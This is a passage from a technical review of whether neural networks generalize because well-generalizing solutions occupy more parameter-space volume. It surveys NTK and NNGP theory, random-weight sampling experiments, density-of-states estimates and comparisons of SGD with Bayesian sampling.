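where r is the fraction of the correction at x that carries over to x′. For gradient descent, r is Θ(x′, x)/Θ(x, x). For a sample from the posterior, r has to be K(x′, x)/K(x, x).

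For instance, suppose the starting outputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, so matching the posterior requires r = 0.5. If the label is 1, the posterior prediction on x′ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. If gradient descent has r = 0.3 instead, its predictions have mean 0.3 and variance 0.79. Lee and colleagues conclude that, in general, gradient descent's predictions do not come from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

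The mean and variance of the outputs of 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, closely followed the tangent-kernel prediction. The NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different.

The two kernels match if gradient descent trains only the last layer. The model is then linear in its trainable weights, and training gives an exact posterior sample. The kernels are also proportional in a network with no biases whose units pass their inputs on unchanged.

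*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives a correction for training all the layers. The covariance of the random starting function lacks the part of Θ that comes from the earlier layers, so the correction adds a fixed random function with the missing covariance. The trained network is then a sample from the posterior, but the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance Θ. Random networks have a different distribution over functions, so even the corrected procedure does not sample functions according to their volume in the original network.

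The tangent-kernel limit is also a poor model of how networks learn mechanisms. As the width n grows, each weight needs to move less, because many tiny changes combine to correct the output. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the relative change in the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/n, and the change in the first and last layers fell as 1/√n. The activity of the hidden units barely changes either. The trained network therefore keeps almost the same random features it started with and only adjusts how they combine.

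If training barely changes a network's random starting features, there is little learned mechanism for volume to predict. For example, networks trained on modular addition can develop circular representations of numbers only if their hidden features change substantially. Lee and colleagues found that some practical networks closely match their linear approximations, but cautioned that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this linear regime.

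### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues studied a simpler model in which all the layers can change. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from a limited number of measurements, each a sum of the entries of W* multiplied by known coefficients. The matrix has low rank, so its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns. In their experiments, W* was a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one, and 15 measurements left ten of the 25 dimensions undetermined.

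The model represents its estimate as a product of d weight matrices,

W = W_d … W_2 W_1

optionally with a nonlinear function between them. The depth is d, and the width k is the size of the inner matrices. Alexander and colleagues compared gradient descent with random guessing, which stops once the training loss falls below a chosen threshold. A solution generalizes if it also gives the right answers for measurements that are independent of the training ones.

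Their first theorem shows that as the width k grows at a fixed depth and threshold, the probability that a solution found by guessing generalizes approaches the probability for a random network that ignores the training data. With Gaussian weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. This happens because each entry of W becomes a sum of many random terms. In the limit the entries are independent Gaussian variables, so fitting 15 measurements gives no information about the other ten dimensions. By contrast, in a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, any three nonzero entries determine the fourth.

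Gradient descent can succeed where guessing fails. Alexander and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, for two-layer linear factorisations with suitable measurements, gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers W* with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. They conclude from this that the volume hypothesis fails when width is large relative to depth.

The second theorem gives the opposite result for depth. For a linear factorisation of depth d and a target of rank one, the probability that guessing fails to generalize is at most proportional to 1/d. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers would stretch it about 58 times as much. A deep product is therefore usually close to rank one, and a matrix close to rank one that fits the measurements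 must be close to W*. The constant in the bound depends on the width, so the volume hypothesis holds in this setting when depth is large relative to width.

The experiments agreed with both theorems. Guessing became no better than chance as width increased, and it approached the performance of gradient descent as depth increased to ten layers.

The comparison has important limits. The width theorem requires a nonlinearity that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, which excludes the common ReLU. It also fixes the threshold in advance, so guessing might still generalize at any given width if the threshold were strict enough. Only the depth theorem rescales the weights so that their product has a fixed size.

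The two methods also differ in the scale of their starting weights. The guarantee for gradient descent requires weights that become extremely small as the width grows, whereas the theorem about guessing keeps their distribution fixed, apart from a standard adjustment for width. The extended hypothesis about mechanisms requires comparing training and volume under the same distribution of weights, which these results don't do.

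Both theorems also concern only the product W. Many different sets of weight matrices have the same product, and the theorems do not establish how often guessing or gradient descent finds each set.

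## Experiments with randomly drawn weights

Drawing weights at random can also test the volume hypothesis in networks too complicated for theorems. The fraction of randomly drawn networks that compute a function f estimates its prior probability P(f), and the functions computed by the networks that fit a training set S are a sample from the posterior P_B(f|S). This procedure doesn't use gradient descent, so any preference for particular functions must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

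### What untrained networks compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured P(f) by drawing up to 10^10 random settings of a network's weights and counting how often each function appeared. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. It could express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions of seven binary inputs.

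If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10^10 draws would be about 10^-19. In fact, some functions appeared very often. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1/(r × 128 ln 2)

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%. Extrapolating the formula to all 2^128 functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude in P(f). The sample could show a range of only about eight, because a function that appears once in 10^10 draws has an estimated probability of 10^-10. Drawing the weights from a different distribution changed the curve very little.

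The common functions were simple, as the coding bound predicts. In a sample of 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had a list of 128 outputs that compressed well. Probability was also related to the size of the function's shortest Boolean expression. When a larger network labelled 1,000 small photographs, the more probable labellings also tended to be simpler.

A typical draw may still produce a rare function. If the formula holds beyond the sample, the hundred million most common functions together account for only about a fifth of draws. The rest produce functions that would each appear about once, or not at all, in a sample of 10^10 draws.

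### Changing the prior

A link between a function's probability and its simplicity doesn't show that this bias toward simple functions affects training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether it does in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the bias. They raised the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks of tanh units, whose outputs lie between -1 and 1. This moves the networks into the chaotic regime. The same change has almost no effect on ReLU networks.

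When the weights were drawn with a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions were so much more numerous that almost all the functions drawn were complex. With a standard deviation of 1, the bias toward simple functions roughly offset the greater number of complex ones, and the draws spread almost evenly across levels of complexity.

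The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors and typically learned a function more complex than the target. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets. Choosing uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

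Larger random weights also change where training starts, so the optimiser might account for part of the difference. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (*Neural Redshift*, 2024) report a result that makes this less likely. They took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one, but training did not end at a complex function.

Most of *Neural Redshift* concerns which parts of an architecture produce the bias. The researchers gave networks random weights, fed them a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the output pattern. One measure was the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce the pattern. Two others, based on polynomials and on compression, gave closely related results.

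| Makes random functions simpler | Has no effect | Makes random functions more complex |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Width | Tanh, Gaussian and sine units |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested, but greater depth and larger weights made the functions computed by tanh networks much more complex.

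Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights set the strengths of a fixed collection of waves, so random weights produce a pattern that looks like white noise. They found this network practically useless, although gradient descent can train it.

A bias towards complexity can help when the target is complex. In one task, networks received a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M. ReLU networks generalized when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, which makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows, they fitted the training data but failed on new inputs. Networks with some other types of unit solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned the strength of the signals entering each unit. Others failed even after tuning, so matching the complexity of the target was not enough.

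### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network made no training errors, a method they called "guess and check." The resulting networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. The researchers argued that volume is the main reason networks generalize, and that SGD has only a secondary effect.

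The slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the setup. The network was LeNet, an early image-recognition design with more than 10,000 weights. It had to distinguish two classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The training sets had 2 to 32 images. The network could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so fitting alone did not guarantee good predictions.

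The training sets were small because fitting larger ones by guessing would take too many tries. A random labelling matches n two-class labels with probability 2^-n, about one in four billion for 32 images. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used other searches without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. These also generalized about as well as SGD, but according to the slides, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves its current solution step by step does not sample solutions in proportion to volume.

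The agreement with SGD also depended on how the researchers compared the networks. Once a ReLU network labels every training image correctly, scaling up its weights can push the loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any label. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights before computing the loss, and compared random and trained networks within narrow bands of normalised loss. According to the slides, SGD would perform much better than guessing without these bands, because most networks found by guessing have a higher loss.

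Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between -1 and 1, an unusually wide range. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network labels every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops while the training images are still close to the boundary between the two classes.

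Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to suit each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because the scale of a layer's weights does not affect the labels a ReLU network predicts.

Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss, which was to divide a network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. This can misrepresent how the network treats its inputs when widths differ. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, which gives a better estimate of how far an image is from the class boundary. Among random networks within a given range of normalised loss, accuracy rose with width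 under the original normalisation but fell under the new one. They therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy, which doesn't depend on the normalisation.

The volume hypothesis is about solutions with equal loss, but comparing average accuracy doesn't hold loss equal. Guessing stops at the first network with no training errors, whereas SGD keeps lowering the loss after that point. Part of the 13.5-point difference in accuracy could therefore come from SGD's lower loss.

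Peleg and Hein found that after a single pass through the training data, networks trained by SGD had normalised losses similar to those of random networks. Within the same band of loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate on average. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks resembled those from ordinary training. They concluded that networks that generalise as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

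Even so, 82.8% is far better than chance. *Neural Redshift* attributes the success of guessing to the architecture. Teney and colleagues could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss function, but not with the network that has no preference among frequencies. So the architecture can make random solutions fairly good, even though SGD finds considerably better ones.

### Measuring volumes too small to hit by chance

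Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volumes of regions that random draws would almost never land in. In physics, the "density of states" is the number of arrangements of a system that have a given energy. For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the volume of parameter space with a given training and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, calculated parameter-space volume for a small network that classified points in a spiral pattern. Among weights with no training errors, those occupying the largest volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with network depth.

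Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, studied more tasks with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating moving particles. In many of their models, the low-loss volume was largest at a test performance that matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this the "high-entropy advantage". The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage is greater in narrower networks and that in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* finds a larger advantage in networks that show grokking.

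These results appear to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. To investigate, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which estimates a density of states with a random walk. They divided networks into cells, each with a particular training accuracy and a narrow range of test accuracies. The algorithm estimates g, the number of weight settings in each cell up to a constant factor:

1. Set g to 1 in every cell, set an update factor f to e (about 2.718), and set all visit counts to zero.
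2. Flip a few weights in the current network, typically between three and nine, and measure the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the new network with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply g by f in the cell where the walk now is, and add one to that cell's visit count.
5. When the visit counts are nearly equal, for example when every cell has more than 80% of the average, reset them and replace f with its square root.
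6. Stop when the natural logarithm of f has fallen from 1 to 2^-17, after 17 such reductions.

Suppose one cell contains a million settings and another a thousand. An ordinary random walk would spend about 0.1% of its time in the smaller cell. If the walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the smaller cell to the larger, it spends equal time in both. The algorithm starts without this ratio and estimates it during the walk. Each visit to a cell raises that cell's g, which makes later moves into it less likely. The visits even out only when the values of g are in the same ratio as the cells' sizes.

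Every step requires testing the network on all the training and test images. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and periodically swapped networks between them. Their longest run took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

Every weight was either +1 or -1, so volume is the number of weight settings. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights and sorted images into ten classes. In the table, "Random" is the test accuracy at which the number of settings with no training errors was highest. Nearly all random solutions would score close to it. The gradient descent column gives the average accuracy of networks trained with a method adapted to binary weights, using the whole training set at each step.

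| MNIST network | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Base | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Base | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Deeper | 30 | 29.5% | 55.2% | 25.7 |
| Deeper | 300 | 70.5% | 78.8% | 8.3 |
| Deeper | 600 | 72.9% | 85.5% | 12.6 |
| Wider | 30 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 28.6 |
| Wider | 300 | 68.7% | 84.1% | 15.4 |
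| Wider | 600 | 77.1% | 89.0% | 11.9 |

Gradient descent was better in every case, but its advantage was much smaller with 600 images than with 30. The same was true on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where the smallest gap was 5.4 points. The deeper network's gap on MNIST grew between 300 and 600 images, but its accuracy varied enough between runs that this could be noise.

### Does more data explain the disagreement?

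Pakman and colleagues propose that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used more. In their account, the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. As the training set grows, the solutions that fit it become more alike, and the accuracy of a typical one approaches that of the solution gradient descent finds.

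The amount of data may not explain the whole disagreement. Pakman and colleagues describe their training sets as intermediate in size between those of the two earlier studies. Even with 600 MNIST images, their largest set, random solutions were about 12 to 14 points behind gradient descent. The experiments therefore don't show that a typical solution would match gradient descent with more data, which the results of Yang and colleagues would require.

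Differences in network width may also matter, since the advantage Yang and colleagues found was greater in narrower networks. Yang and colleagues also selected solutions by low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues required only that the network make no training errors. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with lower loss were more accurate even when all of them fitted the training set, so requiring low loss could itself raise the accuracy of a typical solution.

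The gap also shrinks partly because two accuracies must move closer together as both approach 100%. Comparing error rates gives mixed results. For the base network on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

A smaller gap in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that gradient descent finds more typical solutions, because the peak in the density of states becomes sharper as the training set grows. Near the peak, the logarithm of the density falls roughly in proportion to the peak's sharpness times the square of the distance from it. For the base network on MNIST, the distance between the peak and gradient descent's solutions shrank by a factor of about 2.2 between 30 and 600 images, so its square shrank about fivefold. If the peak became more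 than about five times as sharp, gradient descent's solutions would be rarer relative to typical ones at 600 images than at 30.

The study shows that the solutions gradient descent finds are atypical, but it does not measure their volume, because each published density covers only about ten percentage points of test accuracy around the peak. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the walks covered accuracies from 62.0% to 71.9%, while gradient descent scored 83.2%.

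The effects of width and depth also vary from one study to another:

| Work | Random solutions in wider networks | Random solutions in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues (matrix factorisation) | Worse, approaching chance | Better |
| Peleg and Hein (up to 32 images) | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues (30 to 600 images) | Better | Mixed |

Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved with width while guessing did not, which they took as clear evidence of a bias in the optimiser. Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences between the two experiments to the particular networks and datasets, so results from one architecture don't currently predict results from another reliably. The use of binary weights adds to the uncertainty, because weights in ordinary networks can vary continuously.

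### Total volume and basin size

The experiments also test only one version of the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues add up all the weight settings that fit the training data and have a given test accuracy, wherever they lie in parameter space. The versions of Fan and colleagues and of Scherlis and Belrose concern the size of individual regions instead.

These versions can lead to different predictions. Suppose good solutions fill one large region, while poor solutions fill a million regions, each a thousandth of its size. Random guessing would return a poor solution about 999 times in 1,000, but an optimiser that favoured large regions could still find the good solutions. The poor performance of guessing is therefore evidence against the version based on total volume, but not necessarily against the one based on basin size.

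Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as the basic explanation. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training set, so the same region of parameter space can count as good for one test set and bad for another. They consider simplicity bias better defined because it concerns only how probable each function is when weights are drawn at random.

### From accuracy to mechanism

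Random sampling can show how typical good generalization is among the networks that fit a training set, but not which mechanism the sampled networks use. Test accuracy provides even less information about the mechanism than a list of outputs, since two networks with the same accuracy may make different mistakes. A peak in the density of states at 75% accuracy could therefore include networks that use different mechanisms, in unknown proportions.

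Researchers can tell some mechanisms apart by their outputs on a suitable test set. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted the correct output. They then tested the networks on one set where only the digit was informative and another where only the colour was. Architectures biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. As the researchers increased the complexity that the architecture favoured, the networks became better at using the digit, up to a point. The experiment links the architecture's bias to the cue a trained network uses, but it does not measure how much volume each solution fills, because gradient descent produced the networks.

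To distinguish mechanisms that produce the same output on every input, researchers would have to examine the sampled weights. This is possible in principle because guess and check returns a complete network each time. The Wang-Landau algorithm could also sort networks into cells by mechanism instead of test accuracy, but it would need an automatic way to identify the mechanism at each of the walk's hundreds of millions of steps.

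## Trained networks compared with Bayesian sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested whether gradient descent chooses solutions as random sampling would. Comparing accuracies can't show this, so they checked whether the probability that training produces each function, P_SGD(f|S), is close to the probability that random sampling produces it, P_B(f|S).

### Estimating the two probabilities

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Here, a function means the list of labels the network gave to 100 other images, so 2^100 (about 10^30) functions could fit the training data.

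To estimate P_SGD, the researchers trained a million networks, stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each list appeared. In some experiments on slower networks, they used only a few thousand runs.

The researchers estimated P_B with the NNGP, the infinitely wide limit of a random network, because guess and check would almost never find a random network that fits 10,000 images. A standard formula gives the distribution of the NNGP's test outputs, given that it fits the training images. The researchers took a million draws from this distribution. Each draw is a list of 100 numbers, where positive numbers count as one label and the rest as the other.

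The formula is exact only for squared-error loss. For cross-entropy, the more common loss in classification, the researchers needed a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. They compensated by multiplying all the estimates for each task by a constant. The constant was at most 3.6 for the digits, but 97 for a set of radar measurements and 115,000 for a set of film reviews. With corrections that large, a comparison can show whether two methods give high probability to the same functions, but not whether the probabilities are equal.

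### The match on handwritten digits

With the squared error, the two methods agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Mingard (2025) adds, in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that a single function with one error took up about half of each distribution. The mean error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws.

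For these common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. That is small compared with how much probabilities vary across functions, since the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^-30.

A million samples can't reveal functions much rarer than one in a million. To study rarer functions, the researchers flipped some of the correct test labels at random and calculated P_B for the resulting functions. P_B fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors, over about 200 orders of magnitude. Only about one function in 10^25 makes three errors or fewer, yet such functions dominate the posterior. The researchers could not measure P_SGD for the rare functions and only conjecture that it falls in the same way.

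They also ran a small experiment that did not rely on the Gaussian process. Using the network with seven binary inputs from earlier work on P(f), they drew ten billion sets of random weights and kept those that fitted 32 of the 128 possible inputs. The resulting probabilities were similar in size to those from training. With cross-entropy loss, training roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function. The target functions had to be fairly simple, because random sampling would not have found more complex ones often enough.

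Mingard and colleagues attribute the match to differences in volume so large that they expect them to outweigh the details of the optimiser. They compare this to computer models of RNA evolution, which tend to reach the shapes most common among random sequences because the search finds those shapes first. This argument doesn't require the search to settle into a steady state, so it suits an experiment that stops training at the first perfect score.

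### Where the match weakens

The researchers repeated the comparison with other networks and data. The table gives the share of each method's results that came from functions both methods produced. All four rows use squared error.

| Task | Test items | Share of training runs | Share of Bayesian draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Radar measurements | 50 | 99.8% | 43.1% |
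| Film reviews | 50 | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Digits, with 20% of training labels random | 50 | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The film-review network processes text in sequence and is slow to train, so it was trained only 2,200 times. More runs would probably have raised the overlap. For a convolutional network (a design suited to images) that classified pictures of clothing, both methods produced the same function more than 99% of the time. The agreement is strong, but the functions varied so little that there was almost no distribution to compare.

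The experiment with random labels supports the researchers' explanation. Corrupting the labels reduces the bias towards a few functions, so differences in volume become less extreme. Training runs still reached nearly all the functions with a high posterior probability, but three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian draws. The mean error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the Bayesian draws. The match was also weaker when the training set had 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, with functions from the Bayesian draws accounting for only about 40% of the runs with one optimiser.

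Mingard and colleagues call the optimiser's own influence "second order", meaning small compared with the range of P_B. It can still matter a great deal for accuracy. On the digits, with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, four variants of SGD had these mean errors:

| Optimiser | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% |
| Adam | 2.20% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% |

The posterior does not depend on the optimizer, so volume cannot explain why Adagrad made more than twice as many errors as RMSprop. Adam's error also rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the step size reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better instead.

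### Agreement image by image

The match between functions may be less remarkable than it looks, because it largely follows from a match between individual images. Mingard and colleagues measured p_i, the probability that a network misclassifies test image i. A few images were much harder than the rest. Errors on different images were also close to independent, so multiplying gives a good estimate of a function's probability:

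P(f) ≈ (product of p_i over the images f gets wrong) × (product of 1 - p_i over the images f gets right)

If networks misclassify one ambiguous digit 80% of the time and get all the others right 60% of the time, the function with that single error has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Under this formula, 100 numbers, one per image, determine the probabilities of all 10^30 functions, and only the few hardest images have much effect.

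The formula also produces agreement over a wide range of probabilities from very little information. Suppose both methods misclassify each of ten images 5% of the time and always classify the others correctly. The function with no errors then has a probability of 60%, and a function with four errors has a probability of about 0.0005%. A plot would show the methods agreeing on probabilities that span five orders of magnitude, although they share only a 5% error rate on the same ten images. Mingard and colleagues say that the agreement about p_i helps to explain the agreement about functions.

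Classifiers with similar accuracy don't always agree closely about p_i, even though any reasonable classifier might find the same digits hard. In one experiment, the researchers sampled functions from the neural tangent kernel, which models gradient descent in an infinitely wide network. Its mean error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the NNGP, yet about a third of SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel. According to Mingard's thesis, two low-error functions each had a probability of around 5% under SGD and at most about 0.001% under the kernel. The match between SGD and the NNGP is therefore a real finding about these networks, though a smaller one than it would seem given the 10^30 possible functions.

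Independent errors also limit what the test labels reveal about mechanisms. Suppose half of all networks use a mechanism that misclassifies each of two images 40% of the time, independently, while the other half use one that always classifies both correctly. Then 8% of networks get both images wrong, twice as many as independence across all networks predicts. Mechanisms with distinctive patterns of error would produce departures from independence like this one. The near-independence in the data suggests either that the networks used similar mechanisms or that these 100 images could not tell the mechanisms apart. Departures this small could also have gone unnoticed, because a factor of two is hard to see on a plot that covers many orders of magnitude.

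### Why matching functions need not mean matching mechanisms

A formula shows how loosely a match between functions constrains the mechanism. Let s(m) be mechanism m's share of P_B(f|S), which adds up every mechanism that computes f. Let r(m) be the number of times more often training reaches f by m than random sampling would. With two mechanisms, A and B,

P_SGD(f|S) / P_B(f|S) = s(A) r(A) + s(B) r(B)

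The two methods give f the same probability whenever this average equals 1, even if training doesn't reach A and B in proportion to their volumes. For example, A could have 90% of the volume of f while B accounts for 55% of the training runs that reach f.

A match imposes one limit, that r(m) can't exceed 1/s(m). For example, training can reach a mechanism with 90% of the volume at most about 1.1 times as often as random sampling does. But training might never reach that mechanism, and a mechanism with a millionth of the volume could account for every run.

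Comparing many functions gives more information if the proportions of the mechanisms differ between functions. In the next example, training favours B over A eleven times as strongly as volume does for both functions, f and g.

| | Random sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| f by mechanism A | 54% | 10% |
| f by mechanism B | 6% | 13% |
| **f in total** | **60%** | **23%** |
| g by mechanism A | 4% | 1% |
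| g by mechanism B | 36% | 76% |
| **g in total** | **40%** | **77%** |

This time the preference for B changes the probabilities of the functions, but only by factors of 2.6 and 1.9. Both changes are smaller than the tenfold margin within which the two methods usually agreed on the digits, so a strong preference between mechanisms could go undetected even when the functions give some indication of the mechanism.

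The labels in the main experiment contained little information of this kind. Most networks computed one of a few tens of functions, and identifying one of 30 functions takes only about five bits. All 100 test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so two mechanisms that agree on ordinary digits but disagree on, say, rotated ones would count as the same function.

The comparison is also limited because the NNGP has no learned hidden features. Mingard concludes in a thesis that trained networks match it only if the weights in all but the last layer stay close to their starting values, as they do in very wide networks. Narrow networks can't fit the data this way. In an experiment described in the thesis, a convolutional network with random, fixed hidden layers needed about 1,000 units feeding its final layer to fit the MNIST training set, but only 20 when all its layers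 were trained. The comparison therefore works best in networks where there is little learned mechanism to predict.

### Would a wider test set settle it?

Supporters of the volume hypothesis have two replies. The first is that the bias over functions already rules out nearly all functions. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a summary for general readers by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that only a very strong bias in SGD could overcome differences of 200 orders of magnitude in P_B. If so, any mechanism that computes an improbable function is also improbable, whatever the optimiser does. This is a good argument against mechanisms that perform badly on the test images, but it doesn't help to choose between mechanisms that compute the same probable function.

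The second reply is that, with a wider test set, mechanisms that behave differently on new inputs would count as separate functions. In principle, the hypothesis would then cover every difference in mechanism that ever affects an output.

In practice, the evidence is limited to small test sets, because doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. Mingard and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities for larger sets by multiplying those for smaller ones, but this assumes that errors are independent. They wouldn't be independent on inputs where mechanisms disagree, because a change of mechanism would change many labels together. If half of all networks classify objects by shape and half by colour, then on 20 images where shape and colour conflict, nearly every network will get either all of them or none of them right. Multiplying would give each of these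 outcomes a probability of about one in a million instead of about one in two.

A small test set would be enough if the candidate mechanisms disagreed on all its inputs. One could then compare P_SGD with P_B directly. Mingard and colleagues took all their test items from the same datasets as the training items, so they did not run this comparison.

The argument from differences in volume is also weaker for mechanisms than for functions. In the experiment with random labels, the match broke down as the variation in volume shrank, and the results don't show how much volume varies between mechanisms that agree on the original 100 images.

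### The debate over "Bayesian" training

Joar Skalse, another co-author of the paper, presented the work to AI safety researchers in the post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. A reader objected to the word "Bayesian", and Skalse agreed that it could be mildly misleading. For example, the correspondence depends on how training starts and fails if all the weights start at zero.

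One sceptical reader pointed out that many of the plots depart far from equality and that the paper gives no statistical measure of fit. The reader argued that the plots were good evidence of a bias in the architecture but did not rule out a substantial bias in SGD. After corresponding with Chris Mingard and reading the full paper, the reader roughly estimated the two contributions and accepted that most of the bias comes from the prior. Another objection was that SGD stops at the edge of the region with no training errors, while random samples fall throughout it. Skalse replied that continuing to train after the first perfect score made little difference. In many dimensions, most of a region's volume also lies near its edge, so most random samples fall there too.

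Participants also disagreed about what kind of simplicity the prior favours. A reader commenting on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an explanatory post, called it extremely misleading to say that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity have large volumes, because the experiments measured narrower kinds of simplicity. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure. As a counterexample, Skalse noted in the earlier discussion that a very short program can copy a string of bits, but an ordinary network that learns to copy only odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones.

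The most persistent disagreement, between Mingard and a critic, was about what to expect from larger networks. They largely agreed about the existing evidence. The critic found it unsurprising that the two methods agreed on test images resembling the training data, and expected the match to fail on harder problems because the Gaussian process can't learn features. Mingard replied that the agreement is unsurprising only to someone who already assumes that SGD adds little bias. Mingard proposed treating the architecture as the main source of bias until evidence showed otherwise, but accepted that narrow networks, learned features and very large models were open questions.

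Another commenter doubted that first-order agreement would help with questions about AI safety. The shared bias might explain why a language model answers a nonsensical question in English rather than random characters, but the optimiser's smaller effects might determine whether the answer is an invented fact or a statement that the question makes no sense. If so, a good approximation to the overall distribution could miss the differences that matter most for safety.

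### When networks learn features

Mingard later found the mismatch the critic had expected. For the networks in the original paper, the thesis summarises the relationship as log P_OPT(f|S) ≈ a log P_B(f|S), where P_OPT is the optimiser probability for any variant of SGD and a is usually 1 or slightly more. When a is above 1, training exaggerates the preference for functions that were already probable. With a = 1.2, a function 1,000 times as probable as another under P_B would be about 4,000 times as probable after training.

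This relationship did not hold for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with the classes combined into two groups. The Gaussian process had a mean accuracy of 83.9% and the trained network 85.3%, but they misclassified different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them only about 5% of the time. Since the formula relating the two probabilities could not account for this, Mingard concludes that the trained networks were using features that the prior does not capture, and that P(f) alone cannot explain how networks generalize.

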